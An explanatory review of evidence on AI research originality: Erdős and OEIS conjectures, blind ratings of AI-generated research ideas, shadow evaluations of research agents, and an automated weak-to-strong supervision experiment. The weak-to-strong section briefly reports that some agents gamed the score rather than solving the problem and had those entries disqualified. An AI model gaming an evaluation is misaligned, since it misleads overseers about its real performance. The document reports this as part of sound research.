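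1. Put the graph's n points in some order, then mark a later point that shares an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this.
2. Choose any tree T on k points. An inductive argument shows that the number of ways is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts the cases in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of T rooted at the first point.
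3. Suppose that the graph contains no copy of T. Then C is zero, so 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, and m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain T. Counting something in two ways is one of the oldest techniques in combinatorics, but the choice of what to count is new, and no one working on the conjecture had found it in more than sixty years.

It is hard to say whether this proof is recombination or new insight. No pair of papers contains it in the way that the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's contained Swanson's hypothesis, but every step uses methods a mathematics student would recognise. If a piece can be as small as a counting technique, almost any proof is a recombination, and the category explains little. It may be more useful to note that the model found a short argument experts had missed, without developing a new theory and apparently without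 drawing on an obscure paper.

The repeated attempts also suggest that the model was not reproducing a memorised solution. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 six times and proved problem 126 four times. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom think each set contains three distinct arguments. They also know of no proof of any of the conjectures before August 2026, so there was probably no complete solution for the model to memorise.

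### What access to the literature added

If AI systems solve open problems mainly by reading widely, giving them more to read should help. Adamczewski (2026) tested this in *OEIS Open* on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The full benchmark has 492 conjectures, most of which have probably received little attention. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. On a random subset of 100, with up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved the most, 44.

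Three models attempted the subset of 100 conjectures both with and without an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. Access to the papers did not improve the models' results. At a success rate of around 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit, though a large one seems unlikely.

Several explanations are possible. The models had probably already learned much of the same literature in training, so the comparison mostly measured what they gained by also being able to consult it. The collection stopped in 2022, and for 47% of the full set of conjectures, the encyclopedia lists no references for the underlying sequence. Some conjectures also needed computation more than ideas. For example, a model disproved a bound that Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured for a certain sequence in 2013 by finding that it fails at 550,172. The result is therefore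 compatible with heavy use of published knowledge. It is weaker evidence about a young field like alignment, where Chen and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison.

Reading the literature may help more with attribution. In Feng and colleagues' tests of Aletheia, training the model to use web search greatly reduced invented references, although the model still sometimes misreported what real papers had proved. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions, also grades citations. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the project's 10 problems, but referees thought only 4 of the 10 answers cited earlier work adequately. The model could not have copied the complete solutions, but a reader would often have had trouble telling which parts it had borrowed.

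### What carries over to alignment

The results in mathematics are most relevant to alignment problems with a reliable score. Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs without taking up anyone's time, and on OEIS Open the models' average cost per resolved conjecture was $6 to $10. An agent working on sycophancy can also make many attempts and keep whatever scores well. If recombination was enough to disprove a famous conjecture in geometry, it could plausibly produce large improvements on alignment benchmarks.

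But a benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a checked proof. A model can score well on a sycophancy test by learning the style of its questions and still be sycophantic in ordinary conversation. The DeepMind study had no formal checker, so its results may be closer to what alignment researchers should expect. About two thirds of the answers that Aletheia marked as possibly correct were wrong, and most of the rest answered the wrong question.

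A proof checker would not have caught those misread questions. In one of the OEIS conjectures, the formal version defined the second of two sequences as a copy of the first, and the statement to be proved was that they matched. A model proved it for $3. Mathematicians can usually find such mistakes by reading the formal statement. It would be much harder to state formally what it means for a model not to be scheming, and to notice if the statement left out something important.

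Erdős also supplied the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following rules could be a mathematical object, an idea that was not on any list of open problems. Some alignment work needs a similar step, such as deciding what it would mean for a model to hold a belief over weeks of work.

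Checking whether an idea is new is also likely to be harder in alignment than in mathematics. A theorem has a precise statement that people can look for in older papers, yet checking for novelty was still the slowest part of the DeepMind study. Alignment methods are described less precisely, and one idea can appear under several names, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts found with AI research proposals.

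Mathematicians can also accept a result before they understand it if a proof checker such as Lean has verified the proof. Tao expects AI systems to produce verified proofs faster than people can digest them, and he worries about what that will do to mathematics, but the theorems would still be true. A safety case for a new model can't be verified this way, so if nobody can follow the argument, the company has little reason to rely on its conclusion.

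## Controlled tests of AI research ideas and open-ended projects

Studies of AI research ideas rely mostly on expert opinion because no program can determine whether a proposal is original or worth carrying out the way a proof checker can determine whether a theorem is true. The experts' opinions have varied a great deal depending on what they saw and what they were looking for.

### Blind ratings of AI and human ideas

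*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human-written ones when they didn't know which were which. The study paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one proposal. All the proposals were for prompting methods, which improve a language model's answers by changing its instructions, and the seven topics included safety, bias and factuality. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It retrieved papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers couldn't identify the author from the writing.

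Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The gap remained significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, did not differ significantly.

The reviewers often disagreed. When they were split into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison also favoured the agent. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, the agent generated many ideas while each person contributed one. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the agent's favourites with fairly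 ordinary ideas from the researchers. However, only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, which limited its choice.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The AI ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each took a randomly assigned idea from the first study, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. They spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers.

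| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of those final differences was significant. So the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but it remains uncertain whether the human ideas were better. Random assignment rules out one explanation for the drop, that Si and colleagues had picked ideas whose initial scores were high by chance.

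Much of the fall occurred because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see that it barely beat a simpler one. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. The researchers replaced the human-rater studies in six AI proposals with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

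The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, since trying an idea doesn't make it less new. Reviewers of the finished projects took 53 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the proposals, and may have recognised more of the methods. Disappointing results may also have lowered every score, including novelty.

Six of the projects concerned safety. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen examples, including three on safety. Two were AI ideas for defending models against attacks, with overall scores of 4.8 and 4.5, well above the AI average of 3.41. The third was a human idea, which scored 5.3. Three projects are far too few to show that AI ideas do better in safety than in other topics.

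### How ideas can seem novel and be copied

Gupta and Pruthi used the same agent for 36 of the 50 documents in which their experts looked for copying. The other 14 were showcase examples from earlier projects. The confirmed share of copies is 24%, or 36% including the cases in which they could not reach the earlier authors.

One of the copies was a showcase proposal from the 2024 study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Each step of its method matches a step in a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appears in the proposal as a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the proposal was a copy, but the blind reviewers had not noticed.

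The difficulty of finding the source helps explain this. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. When given the original paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the original, they caught 69% and 51% respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies it was given.

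The high novelty ratings are therefore compatible with the copying. Blind reviewers had half an hour to judge how new an idea seemed, and skillful rewording can make an old method seem new. Some reviewers did look for earlier work, since 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study linked to existing papers as evidence against an idea's novelty. But unlike Gupta and Pruthi's experts, they were not told to presume copying.

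Undetected copies could account for the whole gap in ratings. Suppose that 24% of the AI ideas in the 2024 study were copies that deserved a 2 for novelty, and that reviewers gave them the average 5.64. Correcting those scores would lower the AI average to

0.76 × 5.64 + 0.24 × 2 = 4.77,

slightly below the human average of 4.84.

That correction is fair only if someone searches the human proposals just as thoroughly, because people reuse ideas too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with human papers from 2026, all about automated research, and measured how much of each had already appeared in papers up to 2025. The human papers repeated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals did. Because the human papers include research groups continuing their own work, the paper warns against concluding that the AI proposals are more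 original. Even so, the result means that a copying rate for AI ideas is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with.

### Studies with newer models

Checks for copying have improved. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised 95 recent papers as 380 proposals, some with a new motivation and a different theoretical starting point. Their program breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. It caught 97% of the disguised papers. However, the original was always in a pool of at most 20 papers, so the program did not have to search millions of papers for it. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that this search is the harder part.

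Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that AI ideas can anticipate later research. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from 30 papers presented at a 2025 conference. Another Claude model judged that 407 of the ideas (14%) contained at least one contribution that papers published after March 2026 had established, and none that had appeared earlier. At least 50 later papers cited each of the 30 papers, so these were busy areas where many people were probably looking for the next step. An idea that several groups reach within a few months may not have needed much insight, even though it is new.

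Experts in the more recent studies generally preferred human ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer-science papers and had models propose questions from the same background. Experts preferred the papers' own questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or too close to a single source. In a small blind test for *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the 30 AI ideas novel. An AI judge had got 25 of those pairs wrong, so the sample was far from typical.

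These studies compare AI ideas with much stronger human ideas than the 2024 study did, which may explain why their results seem to contradict it. Sinhahajari and colleagues started from the most-cited 10% of papers in each subfield, whereas most of the 2024 researchers came up with their ideas on the spot. AI ideas may well beat a researcher's ordinary idea on first impression but lose to one that became a successful paper. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment with a newer model, so they don't show whether the gap has changed.

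The same studies give a reason to distrust AI judges of novelty. Sinhahajari and colleagues' AI judges preferred the generated questions, contrary to the experts. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar bias in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses drawn from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No AI judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure. On a nine-point scale, one judge gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a preference that none of the expert data supported. Chen and colleagues' experiment on alignment failures also used AI judges to score novelty.

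### Shadow evaluations of whole projects

To test agents beyond the proposal stage, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the result as a conference submission. The agents could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Supplying the question also makes failures easier to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark that takes its research directions from scientists, explains that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper could reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both.

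The two projects each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first, which is close to alignment research, was to find out whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. Personas matter for safety because they affect how a model behaves in new situations, including how readily it exploits flaws in its training tasks. The second was to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers.

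The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus credits for experiments and full web access. They could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. People fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no hints about the research.

| Authors' grades | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
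| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. Originality was the persona paper's highest mark, and the tabular paper got a 2 for originality and no higher on anything else. So a lack of new ideas was probably not the main reason for either rejection.

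Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure: poor judgement of what good research requires, uncreative responses to problems, an inability to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and a gradual neglect of instructions.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them after small tests with hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent on the tabular project rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist, and spent the remaining days on a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent on the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

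The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, even after as many as fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents gave them similar weight. According to David Africa, who graded the persona paper, its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

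Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results or hidden experiments and thought that, if anything, they gave up attractive claims too quickly.

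### What the agents did with the literature

Both graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, but little of what the agents read appeared in their papers. The persona paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original authors' paper, and the tabular paper had 36, compared with 69. Nguyen thought the alarm the agent finally recommended was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The agent also wrote its own version of a rival method for comparison, although the original code was public.

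The persona project did produce one apparently new finding about alignment. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect. Africa knew of no public paper that reported this. But he also blamed the agent's small datasets for its failure to produce emergent misalignment, which is difficult to trigger even under good conditions, so the finding could be a result of weak training data.

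### Why judgement was the main weakness

Most of what the graders wanted was already available. Africa suggested choosing traits from an established scheme such as OCEAN, the five-factor model of personality. Nguyen asked for tests on real datasets whose contents had shifted over time or between places, which Nguyen noted are plentiful. Neither suggestion required a new concept. Finding these improvements wasn't the main obstacle either, since the AI reviewer had already complained that the traits were hand-picked and that six failed signals did not prove a general claim. The agents had the criticism and the means to act on it, but did not recognise that it undermined their projects.

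That is mostly a lack of research judgement, which is neither literature synthesis nor new insight. Access to more papers would not have helped the agent realize that six quick tests were too few to rule out every possible alarm, and realizing it required no original idea.

A lack of insight may still explain some of the failure. Better judgement would have kept the tabular agent searching, but the agent would still have needed to find a signal that worked. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, while others attribute it to faulty reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early belief.

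### How far two projects can be trusted

Kirgis and colleagues covered only two projects, and they chose questions that they considered open-ended. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own work, so the graders may have been hard on unfamiliar approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

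Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though. The graders mainly complained about problems that others can check, such as tiny datasets and conclusions that did not follow. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, also rejected them. This is limited support, because that reviewer never accepted anything and might have rejected a good paper too.

Kirgis and colleagues found similar problems when they repeated the tabular project with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case the first setup had held the agents back. This agent made better use of real data, but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

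Both models now have more capable successors, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with some of them. Until someone runs the same test on current models, the best evidence about their judgement comes from smaller tasks.

### Choosing experiments with current models

In *rTaste* (October 2026), Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven language-processing papers that were at most about two months old. Each model, working alone or as a team, proposed five cheap experiments based on a paper, predicted their outcomes and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, so the results show what the models would have missed by following their own rankings.

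AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. But "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. About 44% of all proposals matched a list of obvious follow-ups that models had written after seeing only the original paper, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four of the larger models, alone or in teams, began with the same check of the same argument. Only 73 of the 194 experiments also went beyond the paper in a way the judges thought few researchers would have suggested.

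The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had listed first. The judges were also language models, which is a serious weakness given how badly such models have predicted experts' opinions of novelty. Still, the result suggests that current models can propose many worthwhile experiments but are not very good at telling which ones to run.

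Agents that choose their own questions show a similar pattern. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two AI reviewers assess five papers by such agents. Their average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design.

An agent might manage without good judgement if every idea were easy to test, because it could try them all. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically tests ideas for training language models. A search guided by the test results often found meaningful ideas, but tended to stop improving early. They also trained a model to propose ideas that scored well. This improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model learned to stick to simple ideas. Newer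 models might search for longer before they stop improving, but the approach depends on having a score, and neither of the shadow projects came with one.

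## An experiment on weak-to-strong supervision: where the agents' methods came from

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model on the judgements of a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a way to study how people might oversee models much smarter than themselves. People may be unable to judge such a model's work, for instance if it writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can experiment on superhuman models yet, but researchers can substitute a small model for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman model.

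Researchers hope the large model will do better than the labels it learns from. It probably already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the teacher only needs to show it what the task is. However, it could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

The setup also provides a score, which neither of the shadow projects had. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

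Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 70% accuracy has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student with 58% accuracy would have a PGR of −0.1, because it is worse than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks. The share rose to nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers. The student usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, and no method worked consistently across settings.

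### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, reports an attempt to have AARs solve this problem. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses is better. The test data came partly from the same collections as the training data and partly from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

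Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace. They had code for training models and for several published methods, a forum for sharing findings and a store for sharing code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first trained the strong model on all the teacher's labels, and the second used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third started from the strong model's own answers before training, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the teacher. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

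The two researchers were tuning published methods, not looking for new ones, so the experiment doesn't quite compare human and AI inventiveness. Their score of 0.23 is closer to a measure of what retrieval and light adaptation can achieve on this task. That figure seems plausible, since most of the baselines scored around 0.2, and when EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several methods for improving weak-to-strong generalisation, only one showed possible signs of consistent gains. The experiment doesn't show what two people could have done in a week if they had been free to combine methods.

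The 0.97 is also probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. A method that scored well partly by luck would have had a good chance of being kept. Agents also sometimes gamed the score instead of solving the problem, although Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

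### Tracing the five methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in enough detail to compare them with earlier work. They chose these as interesting examples, so the five are probably at least as original as the agents' typical ideas. The best scored 0.93, slightly below the overall record. All five look like literature synthesis, though it is often unclear which kind.

| Method | PGR | Place on the scale | Confidence in the placing |
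|---|---:|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Recombination | Fairly high |
| Expectation-maximisation posterior | 0.78 | Adaptation or recombination | High for synthesis, low for which kind |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Adaptation | Moderate |
| Minimum-description-length curriculum | 0.68 | Adaptation | High |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Recombination | Moderate |

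**Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy.** The first half of this method comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. They took yes-or-no questions, paired each with "Yes" and then with "No", and recorded the model's internal activity for each version. They then looked for a direction in that activity, meaning a weighted sum of its values, that could be turned into a probability that each version is true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Few features of a text other than its truth are likely to meet both conditions.

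The agent applied this to pairs of chat responses, showing each pair in both orders:

1. Find a direction of this kind in the strong model. The search can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so choose the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
2. Give each training example a weight. Examples on which the direction and the teacher agree get a high weight, and the others get almost none.
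3. Train the strong model briefly on examples drawn according to these weights.
4. Make small random changes to the model's adjustable weights, measure how each change affects a fitness score on 200 unlabelled examples, and move the weights in the directions that raise the score. This is an evolution strategy, a kind of optimisation that engineers have used for decades.
5. Repeat the process with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

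The fitness score in step 4 is the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|,

where p is the model's probability that the first response is better, and q is its probability that the first response is better after the two have swapped places. Suppose that p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. The model prefers the same response in both orders, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the model simply favours whatever comes first, so that p and q are both 0.9, the score is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

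This rewards the same two properties as the 2022 method, consistency and confidence. Burns and colleagues used them to fit a small probe and left the model unchanged, whereas the agent also used them to change the model. The agent's final averaging of the two orders also matches a formula in the 2022 paper. The parts are therefore easy to identify, but it is unclear whether someone had already combined them. If so, the agent's method would be an adaptation.

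The agent's use of the teacher's labels may have helped with a known weakness of the original method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the direction this method finds may represent some other prominent feature of the text instead of the knowledge researchers want. Almost ignoring examples where the direction and the teacher's labels disagree would reduce this problem, as long as the direction is mostly right.

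The **expectation-maximisation posterior** method estimates when to trust the teacher's labels. The agent first asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders. It then fits a model of the teacher's errors, in which the error rate depends on factors such as the teacher's confidence and the stability of the strong model's preference. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference into a new label.

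For example, suppose that the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. Suppose also that on similar examples the teacher picks B 20% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The chance that A is better becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44.

If the teacher had picked B equally often in both cases, its label would carry no information and the chance would stay at 70%. The agent trains the student on the new labels, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeats this twice. This method is called expectation maximisation, and it alternates between estimating the hidden answers and estimating the error rates. Statisticians have used it on labels from unreliable raters since the 1970s.

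In their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues mention research on modelling label noise and note that a weak teacher's errors depend on the example. They also tried something similar to the agent's method, multiplying the weak and strong models' probabilities together to make new training targets. This beat simple training on two language tasks but did worse than their main method. The agent's version adds an explicit estimate of when the teacher is wrong. That could count as adapting a standard statistical model to a new kind of rater, or as combining it with the strong model's untrained predictions for the first time.

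Wen and colleagues give **overlap density** as an example of an "alien" idea, but the name comes from an earlier paper on the same problem, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024). Shin and colleagues argued that a student learns most from examples containing both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. For example, a response might be rude and also contain a subtle mistake in reasoning. The teacher marks it down for the rudeness, and the student can learn from that label that such mistakes are bad.

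To find these examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the teacher had low confidence, since these probably contain only hard patterns. Among the rest, they looked for examples whose internal representations resembled those of the examples they had set aside. The agent's procedure is quite different. It gives an example a high score if a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the strong model's representation of it, similar examples have the same label, there are many similar examples, and the teacher is fairly but not extremely confident. It then trains the student on the highest-scoring half.

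The score may not measure overlap at all, because an example with only an easy pattern could do well on every part of it. The agent seems to have kept the name from the earlier work and its aim of choosing informative examples, then built a new procedure from standard tools. Adaptation is probably the best description, although the changes are large.

In the **minimum-description-length curriculum**, the agent trains the student on the half of the data on which the teacher is most confident, then on all of it at a lower learning rate. Minimum description length is the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of it. The agent uses the teacher's confidence as a stand-in for description length, which the method never calculates. The theory is that confident labels contain more structure and less noise.

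Apart from its theory, the agent's method is a familiar one with a second phase added. One of the human baselines already trained on confident labels only. Burns and colleagues had also tried that, and found that it helped only when the teacher's labels were very bad. Moving from easy examples to hard ones is also a standard training technique. The agent's version scored 0.68, nearly three times the best human-tuned result. If that gain is real, a small change to a published method can greatly improve performance, but someone has to run the experiments to find it.

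Finzi, Qiu and colleagues coined the term **epiplexity** in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026) for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A file of random passwords is unpredictable but has almost no epiplexity, because it contains no patterns to learn. Their simpler estimate takes the model's loss (its prediction error) on each training example just before first training on it, subtracts the finished model's loss on the same example, and adds up the differences.

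The agent calculates the fall in loss for each example separately, which is nearly the same as taking a single term from that sum. It first improves the teacher's labels by training the student on each half of the data and using it to relabel the other half. It then moves the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest falls in loss towards "undecided", assuming those labels are mostly noise, and trains on all the data.

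Finzi and colleagues used their measure to compare whole datasets, so the agent found a new use for it by combining it with established ways of handling doubtful labels. The risk is that a model that sees a wrong label several times can memorise it, and the loss on that label then falls just as it would if the label reflected real structure. Finzi and colleagues note that overfitting could affect their own estimate. Memorisation may help explain why epiplexity scored lowest of the five.

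### How human methods would do on the same test

People's methods for this problem also have close precedents. Burns and colleagues describe their most successful method, the confidence term, as closely related to a technique from 2004. They call another method, training a series of gradually larger models, a long-standing idea in alignment. Both are adaptations by the standard used for the agents' methods.

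The most original part of the 2023 paper was probably the problem. Replacing the human supervisor with a small model turned a question about future systems into one that researchers could test in an afternoon. This had a precedent in "sandwiching", a proposal that compares people with different levels of expertise, but it still took research judgement to see that the substitution would be useful and to choose how to measure success. The agents were given both the problem and the score. They may have been about as original as people are at improving methods for a known problem, but the experiment did not test whether they could have thought of the problem.

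Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents were just adding more and more techniques. At first the ideas grew more complex as the scores rose, but then they stayed about as complex while the scores kept improving. So the later gains came more from better choices of what to combine, or from better tuning, than from adding parts.

### What the starting directions contributed

People gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. The directions Anthropic mentions include using interpretability tools and reweighting examples in the dataset. A second team of nine agents received no directions and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. Its improvement over the baseline was roughly three fifths of the directed team's, but that share is imprecise because there was only one team of each kind.

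The undirected agents did worse because they converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the directed team stayed much more spread out. The researchers tracked this by having Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread. For nine agents, the entropy is 3.2 bits if each works on a different family, 1 bit if five work on one family and four on another, and zero if they all choose the same family.

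People may therefore have done some of the recombining. According to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, an online summary of the experiment, one of the agents' directions was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out a model's knowledge without labels). The 0.93 method does that. If its agent started from that direction, a person had already chosen which two literatures to combine, and the agent worked out how. The agents could also have picked up the terms "overlap density" and "epiplexity" from their directions, their training data or something they read during the run.

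More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In development runs, when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and assigned them to the agents, the scores were much lower. The ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work, much like the AI proposals that lost their lead once researchers carried them out. Giving the agents a fixed workflow also lowered their performance. Without one, they tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption before training a full model.

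The development runs also provide some evidence about how agents find things to combine. Wen and colleagues tried storing the agents' shared findings in a database with keyword search, then behind a search agent, and then as a full copy in every workspace. The full copy worked best, though none of these comparisons was a full-scale test. They think this was because agents could browse and come across findings they would not have known to search for. Swanson's reading had the same advantage over an ordinary literature search.

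### Results on other data and in production

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. This is good evidence that its success on chat responses did not come just from repeated testing on the same examples. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

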